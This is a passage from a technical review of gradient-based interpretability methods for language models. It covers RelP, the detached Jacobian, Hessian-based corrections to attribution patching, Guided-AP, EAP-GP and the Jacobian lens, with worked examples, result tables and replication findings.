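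Kramár and colleagues analysed a similar toy model. Freezing always helped when the angle between the old and new activations was more than 60 degrees and the new activation was at most twice as long as the old one, but it often hurt at smaller angles. These rules estimate large changes better but no longer give the exact local derivative, so they suit patches to the whole residual stream better than patches to a single head.

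### How well RelP agrees with activation patching

Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. The table gives each method's correlation with the effects measured by real patching, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
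| GPT-2 small | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.75 / 0.97 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.67 / 0.88 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.74 / 0.85 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.73 / 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 / 0.95 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.87 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.68 / 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.23 / 0.55 |
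| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.39 / 0.77 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was already accurate. The largest gains were for MLP outputs, including GPT-2's first MLP layer, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable. But RelP's correlations for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, were only 0.55 to 0.62, so its near-perfect results in small models may not carry over to large ones.

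The experiment tested the residual stream and the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers. These are large units, where freezing should help most. Correlation also does not reflect the overall size of the estimates, and a few large effects can dominate it. Jafari and colleagues did not use the attention rule in these experiments, so RelP still relied on the ordinary softmax gradient. That may be why the gains for attention outputs were usually small.

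In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied RelP to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, this time with frozen attention weights. On subject–verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost all settings and needed one backward pass instead of ten. They also report that RelP was the best attribution method on MIB, though the GIM comparison did not include RelP.

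Part of their success came from scoring the activations inside an MLP layer, whereas earlier comparisons had treated the entries of the layer's output as its neurons. This change made circuits about 100 times smaller, even with integrated gradients. Combined with the change in scoring method, it made neurons perform as well as sparse autoencoder features. The large advantage that Marks and colleagues found for features may therefore owe much to the units and scoring method they used for neurons.

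Freezing the attention weights, as in attribution graphs, hides why the model attended where it did. Queries and keys score zero, and so does any earlier component that affects the output only by changing where the model attends.

RelP can also work without a comparison prompt, by multiplying the coefficient by the activation itself. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses this version to find neurons involved in subject–verb agreement, and treats the scores as hypotheses to check with causal tests.

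Different backward passes can select very different circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares RelP with EAP-IG on six tasks in five models. The average rank correlation between their scores on the same example was 0.36. Of the components that either method found for a given task, 23% were found by both, and for neurons the figure was 16%. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped much more, at 56%. A circuit therefore reflects the scoring method as well as the model, and agreement with one method is not enough to show that a component matters.

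### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied freezing to the whole model. With the normalisation divisors, attention weights and nonlinear part of each MLP layer held constant, every remaining operation is linear. The models Golden studied also add no constant terms in their linear layers, so the model reduces to one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's final vector:

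y = Σᵢ J⁺ᵢxᵢ

Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian, because the software detaches the frozen values from the gradient calculation. In 32-bit arithmetic, the reconstruction error was about a millionth of the output's variation. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output. The method worked on models from several families, including Llama 3.3 70B, and needs no extra training.

The exact match holds only at the input used to compute the matrices. For example, the toy response M = 3a − a² can be written as a × (3 − a), and freezing the bracket at a = 1.5 gives a coefficient of 1.5. Multiplying this by a reproduces the output of 2.25, which is also the true effect of setting a to zero. But with the coefficient fixed at 1.5, raising a by 0.1 would raise M by 0.15, when M actually falls by 0.01.

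An exact match also does not determine how to divide the credit. Many MLP layers multiply the outputs of two branches. If those outputs are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Golden freezes the first branch and so assigns all 6 to the second, while the half-rule assigns 3 to each. Both reproduce the output exactly, but they can give very different scores to the components that feed the two branches.

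## Errors from curvature: detecting and correcting unreliable estimates

AtP*, GIM and RelP change the backward pass through particular operations, such as softmax or normalisation. A more general approach is to measure curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the activation changes. Zhang and Wang use curvature to flag unreliable attribution patching estimates and to correct them.

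### The second-order term

The second derivatives of the metric form a matrix called the Hessian, H. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for entry i of the activation changes as entry j changes. Adding this information to the first-order formula gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. The second multiplies each second derivative by the two matching entries of δ, adds the products and halves the total. If H changes smoothly, the remainder is on the order of the cube of δ's length, so halving a small δ cuts the remainder to about an eighth.

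In the toy response M = 3a − a², the first-order estimate for a step from 0 to 1 was 3, and the true effect was 2. The second derivative is −2 everywhere, so the correction is ½ × 1 × (−2) × 1 = −1, which removes the error. The corrected estimate is exact because the slope changes at a constant rate, which is rarely true in a transformer.

With a large patch, the correction can make the estimate worse. For example, M = e^(−a) falls steeply at first and then levels off. If a patch moves a from 0 to 3, the true change in M is −0.95. The slope at 0 is −1, so the first-order estimate is −3. The second derivative at 0 is 1, so the correction is +4.5. The corrected estimate is +1.5, which has the wrong sign and a larger error than the first-order estimate.

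Zhang and Wang deal with this by dividing the patch into K equal steps and recomputing both derivatives at the start of each. Five steps give −0.88 in this example. The theoretical bound on the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

### Computing the correction

For a residual stream vector of 4,096 numbers, the Hessian has almost 17 million entries. The correction needs only the Hessian-vector product (HVP), Hδ, which software can compute without building the matrix:

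1. Run a backward pass to get ∇M, and keep a record of the calculation so that it can be differentiated too.
2. Take the dot product ∇M·δ, with δ held fixed. This is a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number to get Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ and halve it.

In timings published by ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient in JAX, and four to five times as long for transformers in PyTorch. Zhang and Wang measured a running time about 2.8 times that of attribution patching on GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M.

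A single HVP gives the correction for one component if δ contains only that component's patch shift. Zhang and Wang also describe a version that uses less compute by putting the patch shifts of all components into one HVP and taking each component's part of the result. These parts include interactions between components, which are irrelevant to the effect of patching one component alone.

Suppose M = A × B, where A and B are separate components that both change from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone leaves M at 0, but the combined HVP gives each a correction of 0.5. Averaging the gradients from the two prompts also gives each 0.5.

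Such interactions can be much larger than a component's own curvature. In Qwen3-8B, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* measured the ratio of the root sum of squares of each head's interactions with other heads to that head's own second derivative. With all 1,152 heads included, the median ratio was 77.

### The reliability score

Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate gives Zhang and Wang's reliability score:

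R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|)

A higher score means a less reliable estimate. For the toy patch from 0 to 1, the score is 2/(2 × 3) = 0.33, because the correction is a third as large as the estimate. For the patch to e^(−a), the score is 1.5.

Zhang and Wang tested whether the score could detect estimates that were wrong by more than 50%, using 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.70, which means a bad estimate scored higher than a good one 70% of the time. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. In a set of 1,000 components, it would flag 400 estimates, 144 of them correctly, and miss about 18 bad ones.

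The detector worked much better for components that matter more. When Zhang and Wang divided components into quarters by patch shift or by real effect, the AUC was above 0.97 in every quarter except the lowest. A ratio is unstable when its denominator is close to zero, which may explain part of the difference.

The recommended workflow, Screen–Flag–Fix, runs attribution patching on every component, flags estimates with high reliability scores (higher means less reliable), and corrects only those. On indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the benefit of correcting every head with a reported 28% of the computation. But the score already contains δᵀHδ, so anyone who has computed it can apply the one-step correction to every component with almost no extra computation. Flagging saves computation only if the next step requires more of it, as a multi-step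 correction or activation patching does.

### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that corrections for local nonlinearity miss most of the error because it comes from the network after the patched component. Their main evidence concerns neurons patched before their nonlinear function, f. Across three model families, the curvature of the metric with respect to a neuron's input z was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of f itself, f″(z), and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting estimates with f″(z) produced errors of more than 750%.

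This comparison does not separate the two sources of curvature. By the chain rule,

d²M/dz² = M′ × f″(z) + M″ × f′(z)²

where M′ and M″ are the first and second derivatives of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The first term comes from the neuron's own nonlinearity and the second from the later network. Using f″(z) alone leaves out M′. If the later network simply multiplied the neuron's output by 5, it would add no curvature, yet d²M/dz² would still be five times f″(z). Differences in M′ between neurons could also explain the low correlation.

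Their other results suggest that a neuron's own nonlinearity often matters more. Patching a neuron before or after its nonlinearity has the same real effect, but in Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% before the nonlinearity and 4.3% after it. The HVP correction reduced these errors to 11.7% and 4.0%. Scoring neurons after the nonlinearity therefore avoids most of the error without correction.

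The argument is stronger for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patched the heads' outputs, which come after the softmax, so all the curvature in those tests came from later operations.

### How much the correction helps

For the main comparison, Zhang and Wang averaged the absolute errors for the five heads with the largest real effects in each setting, then divided that average by the range of real effects. The metric was the log-probability of the correct token.

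| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step HVP | Five-step HVP | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% | 54.71% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% | 34.07% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% | 77.68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – | 30.56% |
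| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | – | 71.35% |

The correction worked well on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Five steps brought the error only slightly below its original value. On factual recall in Llama, five steps removed less than a tenth of the error.

Curvature along the path probably does not explain all the remaining error. If the error fell with the square of the number of steps, five steps would reduce the 47.48% error in Pythia-410M to about 1.9%. Integrated gradients should also approach the exact effect when only one head's activation changes, but their error was still 18.47% with 35 steps.

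Zhang and Wang also report that the one-step correction reduces errors on attention heads by 72–90%. They describe this as a reduction in the top-five error, but their appendix shows that it is a reduction in the median error across all heads, which fell from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correction therefore helped most with estimates that were already fairly accurate.

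Many of these tests replaced one token with a random one, but the correction also helped with more natural prompts. For pairs such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Colosseum is located in", it reduced the mean absolute error by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M. For sparse autoencoder features in two layers of GPT-2 small, it reduced the error by more than 80%, although the uncorrected estimates already correlated above 0.999 with the real effects.

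Given the same number of backward passes, the five-step correction and integrated gradients tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did slightly better on the other two. Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible for the largest models, at about 25 GPU-days per task, but by their own count the five-step correction needs the same ten backward passes per head. The correction was presumably feasible in Llama because they combined many heads in each Hessian-vector product. If so, its scores also include interactions between heads.

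GIM had a larger error than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This is partly because GIM is designed to capture the importance of components that act together, while this test measures the effect of patching each head alone.

Zhang and Wang also used their corrected scores to build circuits on the MIB benchmark. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the measure of retained performance was 1.19 with EAP, 1.83 with EAP-IG and 2.24 with the five-step correction. The correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on each of two measures in five of six settings. The exception was IOI in Gemma 2 2B, where EAP-IG scored 3.29 and the five-step correction scored 2.15.

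### An underestimated head

Curvature errors can change which heads make a shortlist. On 50 IOI prompts, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11) had a real patching effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The HVP correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, above the threshold of 0.3.

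Without the correction, a researcher who retested only the top 20 heads would have missed L4H11. With it, the estimated top ten included 90% of the true top ten heads, up from 80%. The corrected estimate for L4H11 was still only about half the real effect.

The head's true rank also depends on the intervention. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) found that replacing L4H11's output with its mean had almost no effect, although the head contributed substantially in combination with others. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show more generally that the effect activation patching assigns to one component also includes its interactions with others. The rank of seventh is therefore specific to swapping names in these prompts. Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues earlier classified it as a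 previous-token head, which carries information from each token to the next position.

### Learning corrections from exact measurements

Correcting a flagged head with its own HVP takes at least one extra backward pass. Patching the head takes only one forward pass, which uses less compute and gives the exact effect. Zhang and Wang's later paper with Minxing Zheng, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, presents Guided-AP, a method that uses a small number of these exact results to correct the estimates for unpatched components.

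The simpler version works on a single pair of prompts and one layer at a time. With a budget of 256 patches, the steps are:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and patch eight random neurons from each.
3. Subtract the estimate from the real effect for each of these 64 neurons, and take the median difference.
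4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates and use their exact effects.
5. Add the median difference to the estimate for every neuron that has not been patched.

Suppose five of the differences are −0.02, −0.03, −0.02, +0.01 and −0.40. The median is −0.02, but the one large error pulls the mean to −0.09. The median is therefore a better correction for a typical neuron. Many of the outliers are handled separately by patching the neurons with the largest estimates.

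The method depends on the errors in a layer mostly having the same sign. In Gemma 2 9B, at least three-quarters of them did in 43–51% of cases, depending on the task. The sample also has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median difference from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings.

Guided-AP had a lower mean absolute error than spending the same running time on patching the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, the error was 17% lower on IOI, 26% lower on factual recall and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover only 1% of the neurons in a layer, the error was 14–18% lower.

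A smaller test on IOI in Gemma 2 9B included the HVP corrections and integrated gradients, applied to 256 neurons with large estimates. The relative error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute real effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
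| One-step HVP | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Four-step HVP | 1.314% | 131.52 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 1.313% | 73.76 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons with the four-step HVP took longer than measuring all 14,336 with activation patching. In another experiment, one HVP took as long as about 15 patches, partly because the patches ran in batches and the HVPs one at a time.

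Attribution patching was already accurate in this setting, so Guided-AP could improve the shortlist only slightly. Both Guided-AP and patching the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction matters more when a researcher needs accurate effects for the whole layer. Patching the largest estimates took 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds per layer to bring the average error on IOI below 1%, compared with 2.1 seconds for Guided-AP. On subject–verb agreement, 32 patches were enough and took less time than Guided-AP.

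The second version learns each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts. The researchers made 1,600 exact measurements across 50 prompts, then used them to correct the heads' estimated average effects over 100 new prompts, without patching the new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error in the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers instead used the same measurements directly as the average effects, the errors were 6 to 15 times as large as with the corrected estimates.

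The learned errors do not always transfer. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction increased the error by 52%. The researchers measured each head's error on prompts where its estimate was large, and that error may differ from the head's average error. Where the correction helped, it took roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the initial computation. For shorter analyses, direct patching was a better use of the same computation.

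### Moving the path away from flat regions

Guided-AP and the HVP correction are meant to match the effect of patching one component. EAP-GP is meant to find better circuits, and it scores connections, as EAP-IG does. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the straight path used by EAP-IG can pass through saturated regions. For one connection in GPT-2 small on IOI, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path, so points there contributed almost nothing to the score.

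EAP-GP lets the model determine the path. It starts at the base-run activation, γ₀, and measures the squared distance between the current output and the source run's output. It then moves one unit in the direction that reduces this distance fastest:

γₖ₊₁ = γₖ − gₖ/‖gₖ‖

Here gₖ is the gradient of the squared distance at the current point. The score then uses the average gradient of the metric along this path, as in EAP-IG.

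Avoiding flat regions can make the estimated effect too large. The earlier function rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the path and is flat over the second. Its average slope over the whole path is 1, which is the correct effect, but averaging over only the steep half would give 2. The flat half belongs in the average because the function does not change there. EAP-GP's update rule also does not guarantee that the path ends at the source-run activation. EAP-GP scores are therefore better suited to ranking connections than to estimating patching effects.

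EAP-GP's rankings did produce better circuits on several tasks. In GPT-2 small, circuits with 2.5% of the connections, or about 800, had a faithfulness on IOI of 80.1% for EAP-GP, 62.5% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. On subject–verb agreement, EAP-GP reached 96.1% and EAP-IG 84.6%. The advantage on IOI almost disappeared in GPT-2 XL, where circuits with 2.4% of the connections scored 83.0% for EAP-GP, 81.3% for EAP-IG and 82.3% for EAP. The paper gives conflicting results for the same circuit size on the task of predicting a later year in GPT-2 small. EAP-GP leads 99.8% to 97.6% in one place and trails 99.0% to 99.5% in another.

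On IOI, scoring took 12.6 seconds with EAP, 49.7 with EAP-IG and 232.5 with EAP-GP. Running EAP-GP for more than five steps added computation but sometimes lowered its faithfulness.

### Choosing by budget

Zhang and Wang recommend the one-step HVP for models with at least 8 billion parameters, and the five-step version or integrated gradients for smaller ones. Based on the later timings, exact patches are preferable to these methods for measuring components one at a time.

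| Computation available beyond attribution patching | Choice |
|---|---|
| None | Use the estimates as they are, and score neurons after their nonlinearity |
| One more backward pass per prompt pair | Average the gradients from the two prompts |
| Up to a few hundred forward passes per prompt pair | Patch the components with the largest estimates; if the whole layer matters, use 32 to 64 of the patches for Guided-AP's random sample |
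| One forward pass per component | Patch everything |
| Enough for thousands of prompts on one task | Learn each component's average error, and check the correction on new prompts before using it |

For circuits made of connections, EAP-IG is a reasonable default, though it takes about four times as much compute as EAP. EAP-GP is worth trying if the EAP-IG circuit is not faithful enough and there is enough compute for another fivefold increase.

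A combined HVP can still help decide where to use a limited number of patches. In Pythia-410M, for instance, the reliability scores on IOI were highest in layers 11 to 15, where attribution patching also made its largest errors.

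## The Jacobian lens: averaging sensitivity over many contexts

The methods so far score heads, neurons, features or connections by their effect on a single metric, using gradients from particular prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic look for influential directions in the residual stream and average derivatives over many texts. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, assigns each vocabulary token a direction at each layer. Moving the residual stream slightly in that direction makes the model, on average, more likely to output that token at the current position or a later one.

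Researchers can use these directions to translate an activation into a ranked list of words, including words the model never outputs. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8".

### Building the lens

A small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final-layer stream at position t and at every later position t′. Each of these effects has its own Jacobian, and the lens averages them all:

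J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average, E, covers every starting position t, every position t′ from t onward, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to the model's training data. The result is one square matrix per layer, with one row and one column for each dimension of the residual stream.

Because the later quantity is a vector, a single backward pass is not enough. Gurnee and colleagues give this procedure:

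1. Run the model on one sequence and save the residual stream at every layer.
2. Pick entry i of the final-layer vector and add up its values across all positions.
3. Run a backward pass from this sum to get the gradient at every layer and position.
4. At each layer, average the gradients over positions. The result is row i of that layer's matrix.
5. Repeat for every entry, then average the matrices over all sequences.

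The gradient at position t includes only effects at t and later. The procedure sums these effects, while the formula averages them. If every pair of positions has equal weight in the average, the two resulting matrices differ only by a constant factor, which is 64.5 for 128 tokens. The readout's normalisation step cancels this factor.

For a model with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, 1,000 sequences take about 4.1 million backward passes. Fewer sequences also work, and each model needs the computation only once. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, reports that four sequences took about an hour on eight GPUs for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters.

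### From the matrix to a list of words

To read an activation, the researcher replaces all the remaining layers with J_ℓ, then applies the model's own final steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding. The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors, one per token. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also includes the final normalisation's learned scaling in each token's direction, because that scaling affects the score.

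Suppose the residual stream has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and that on average the layers after it map them to h₁ + 2h₂ and h₂ at the final layer. If the unembedding takes the score for "spider" from the first final-layer entry and the score for "ant" from the second, their J-lens vectors are (1, 2) and (0, 1). For the activation (1, 3), "spider" scores 1 + 2·3 = 7 and "ant" scores 3.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to the middle layers, as if J_ℓ left every vector unchanged. In this example it scores "spider" 1 and "ant" 3, so it ranks the wrong word first. The logit lens works best in late layers, where few layers remain to change the representation.

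The J-lens score is closely related to gradient times activation, because a J-lens vector is roughly the average gradient of a token's logit. Both methods have the same weakness, since they apply a small-step estimate to the whole activation. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that the J-lens readouts are meaningful, so the case for the lens depends on experiments.

### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

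Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many contexts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with the way the concept is used in that prompt. On the question about webs, a step towards "spider" may raise the logit of "8". Few other texts contain questions about legs, so this effect should shrink in the average, while the effect on the word "spider" should recur.

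Averaging also cancels large effects that change sign between contexts. Suppose a step in some direction raises a token's logit by 4 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 4 in the other half. The direction's average effect on that token is zero, so it gets a score of 0 even though it changes the logit in every context, while a direction that always raises the logit by 1 gets a score of 1.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, separate the causes of cancellation. For a direction v of length 1,

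‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The factor a(v) is the average size of the response. The factor ρ_τ(v) is the share of that size that remains after averaging over later positions within a context, and ρ_c(v) is the share of the result that remains after also averaging over contexts. In the example with +4 and −4, a(v) is 4 but ρ_c(v) is zero. If the response instead alternated between +3 and −3 from one position to the next, ρ_τ(v) would be close to zero.

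The lens therefore favours information that changes slowly, such as a document's topic, over information that changes from word to word. It also favours directions that later layers process the same way whatever the context. A direction's effect could reverse in some contexts, such as after the instruction "today is opposite day". On held-out text in four open models, J-lens directions were consistently more coherent than random ones. Ostrow and colleagues also propose lenses that weight later positions in a wave pattern, to pick up effects that change faster.

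None of the three factors depends on how much real activations vary along v, so a direction can account for very little of the variation in activations and still dominate the lens. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that about 25 J-lens vectors are meaningfully active at a time in the middle layers, and together explain at most 10% of the variance in the activation. The rest may still matter, since it may include everything whose effect depends on context.

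The formula weights near and distant positions equally, but the readout may mostly concern the near ones. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) breaks the readout down into predictions of a few concepts over a short horizon.

### Finding unspoken intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens. The tuned lens has a matrix and a constant vector for each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

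The comparison used six kinds of prompt. Each required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output, such as an animal in a question about its legs, or a planned rhyme. The researchers chose one position in each prompt and checked whether the concept was among the top k words at any layer. They combined the success rates for different values of k into a single score.

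| Kind of prompt | J-lens compared with the logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step factual question | Slightly better | Worst |
| Passage that evokes an unnamed concept | Slightly better | Recovers almost nothing |
| Question in another language | Much better | Worst |
| Arithmetic with several operations | Much better | Worst |
| Rhyming couplet | Much better | Recovers almost nothing |
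| Misspelled word | Much better | Worst |

The tuned lens did especially badly where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. A readout can predict the punctuation correctly without including the concept behind the sentence.

A question about the colour of a planet shows how the lenses differ across layers. The J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also listed "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but before about 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens listed "red" from 38% depth onward, so "Mars" never reached the top. The comparison's score ignores these timing differences because it counts a concept as found wherever it appears.

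In Claude Opus 4.5, the J-lens also showed the steps of "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7". The first result, 21, reached the top of the list at about 71% of the model's depth. The second, 42, reached it about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Activation patching indicated the same depths.

### Regression and later computation

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests why the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. A regression learns which outputs usually accompany an activation, including outputs that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian instead measures the response to a tiny change, usually too small to switch further computation on or off.

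Suppose an activation a is 1 in texts about spiders and 0 in all others. Later layers add 3a to the logit of "spider", and add 2 to the logit of "eight" whenever a is above 0.5. Across texts, both logits are higher when a is 1, so regressing each logit on a gives slopes of 3 and 2. The derivative is 3 for "spider" but 0 for "eight", because a small change from either 0 or 1 doesn't cross the threshold. The regression therefore links a to "eight", the next step of the computation, as well as to "spider", the current one.

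The argument has limits. If later layers added 2a to the logit of "eight" instead of switching at a threshold, the derivative would also be 2. More generally, by Stein's lemma, the average gradient of a smooth function equals its least-squares regression slope when its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. In the spider example, the average gradient and the slope differ because a is never near the threshold. If a were Gaussian, some of its values would fall near the threshold, and the steep rise there would make up the difference.

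Yan and colleagues use this lemma to analyse the J-lens as an approximate regression. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Earlier positions also influence the output, and a regression can attribute their effects to the activation if they are correlated with it.

The experiments support the J-lens better than this argument does, but they don't isolate the effect of using derivatives instead of regression, because the tuned lens fits only the next-token prediction while the J-lens also includes effects on later tokens. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came from a vector that is the same for every input.

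### Changing the intermediate step

A word in the readout might have no influence on the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues also removed the part of the activation along the intermediate concept's vector. They used KL divergence to measure how much this changed the output. On two-step questions, removing J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens directions for the same words.

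In a stronger test, they exchanged one concept for another. Let v_s be the J-lens vector for the original concept and v_t the one for its replacement. The researchers find the two coefficients that best describe the activation in terms of v_s and v_t, then swap them. If the coefficients are 5 and 1, the new activation is

h − 4v_s + 4v_t

Any part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position in the question about webs, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

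They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the top prediction in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 questions, each figure is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Swaps with logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

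Swapping intermediate concepts, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect at earlier layers than swapping answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the animal swap doesn't work just because the "spider" vector contains some of the "8" vector. If that were the reason, the swap would change the answer directly, without a later step that looks up the number of legs, and both kinds of swap should work at the same layers.

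Another experiment tested whether different computations use the same direction. For instance, the researchers swapped the "France" direction for the "China" direction in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the matching answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and mostly failed when the original concept was barely present in the readout. In some tasks, swapping even a prominent word changes nothing, so a prominent word can be irrelevant to the task.

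Gurnee and colleagues compare the information in these directions to a global workspace, a proposed store in the human brain whose contents many processes can use. The method doesn't depend on this comparison, and the invited review takes no strong position on it.

### Variants and number of texts

The lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer before the end because including the final layer sometimes added noise to the readout. Gurnee and colleagues also tried holding attention weights fixed, counting only the current position or only later ones, and taking medians instead of means. Most variants performed similarly, though holding attention weights fixed could increase the effect of removing a direction.

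However, the later positions seem to matter. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that variants that count only the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens on the tests of intermediate concepts. In the reviewer's example, a sentence about Michael Jordan, the model may retrieve "basketball" as soon as it processes "Jordan", although the word is unlikely to come next. A lens that counts only the next token would probably not list it.

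The number of texts matters less. With only 10 sequences, the J-lens already beat both alternatives, and the remaining 990 improved it modestly. A sequence of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of starting and later positions, so even 10 sequences give 82,560 Jacobians to average, though those from the same text are not independent.

### Replications in Qwen and GPT-2

For the invited review, the reviewer built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They used 25 sequences and left out the first four tokens of each, which had unusually large activations. The results were mixed:

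| Test | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Question in another language | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Misspelled word | Replicated |
| Unnamed concept | Low scores, but related words ranked much higher than others |
| Swapping the item the model reports | Weak positive effect |
| Two-step factual question | Weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhyming couplet | Failed |
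| Arithmetic | Failed |

The reviewer still finds the main claims convincing and says the failures may come from mistakes or a less capable model. The two-step result is a more specific problem because it leaves open the explanation that the timing test ruled out in Sonnet. The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related. Harder questions would help settle this. Until then, the strongest evidence that J-lens directions carry separate reasoning steps comes from Anthropic's own models.

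A replication on GPT-2 small and medium found more negative results. It used 60 new prompts to test how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token. The logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Building the Jacobian lens from 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

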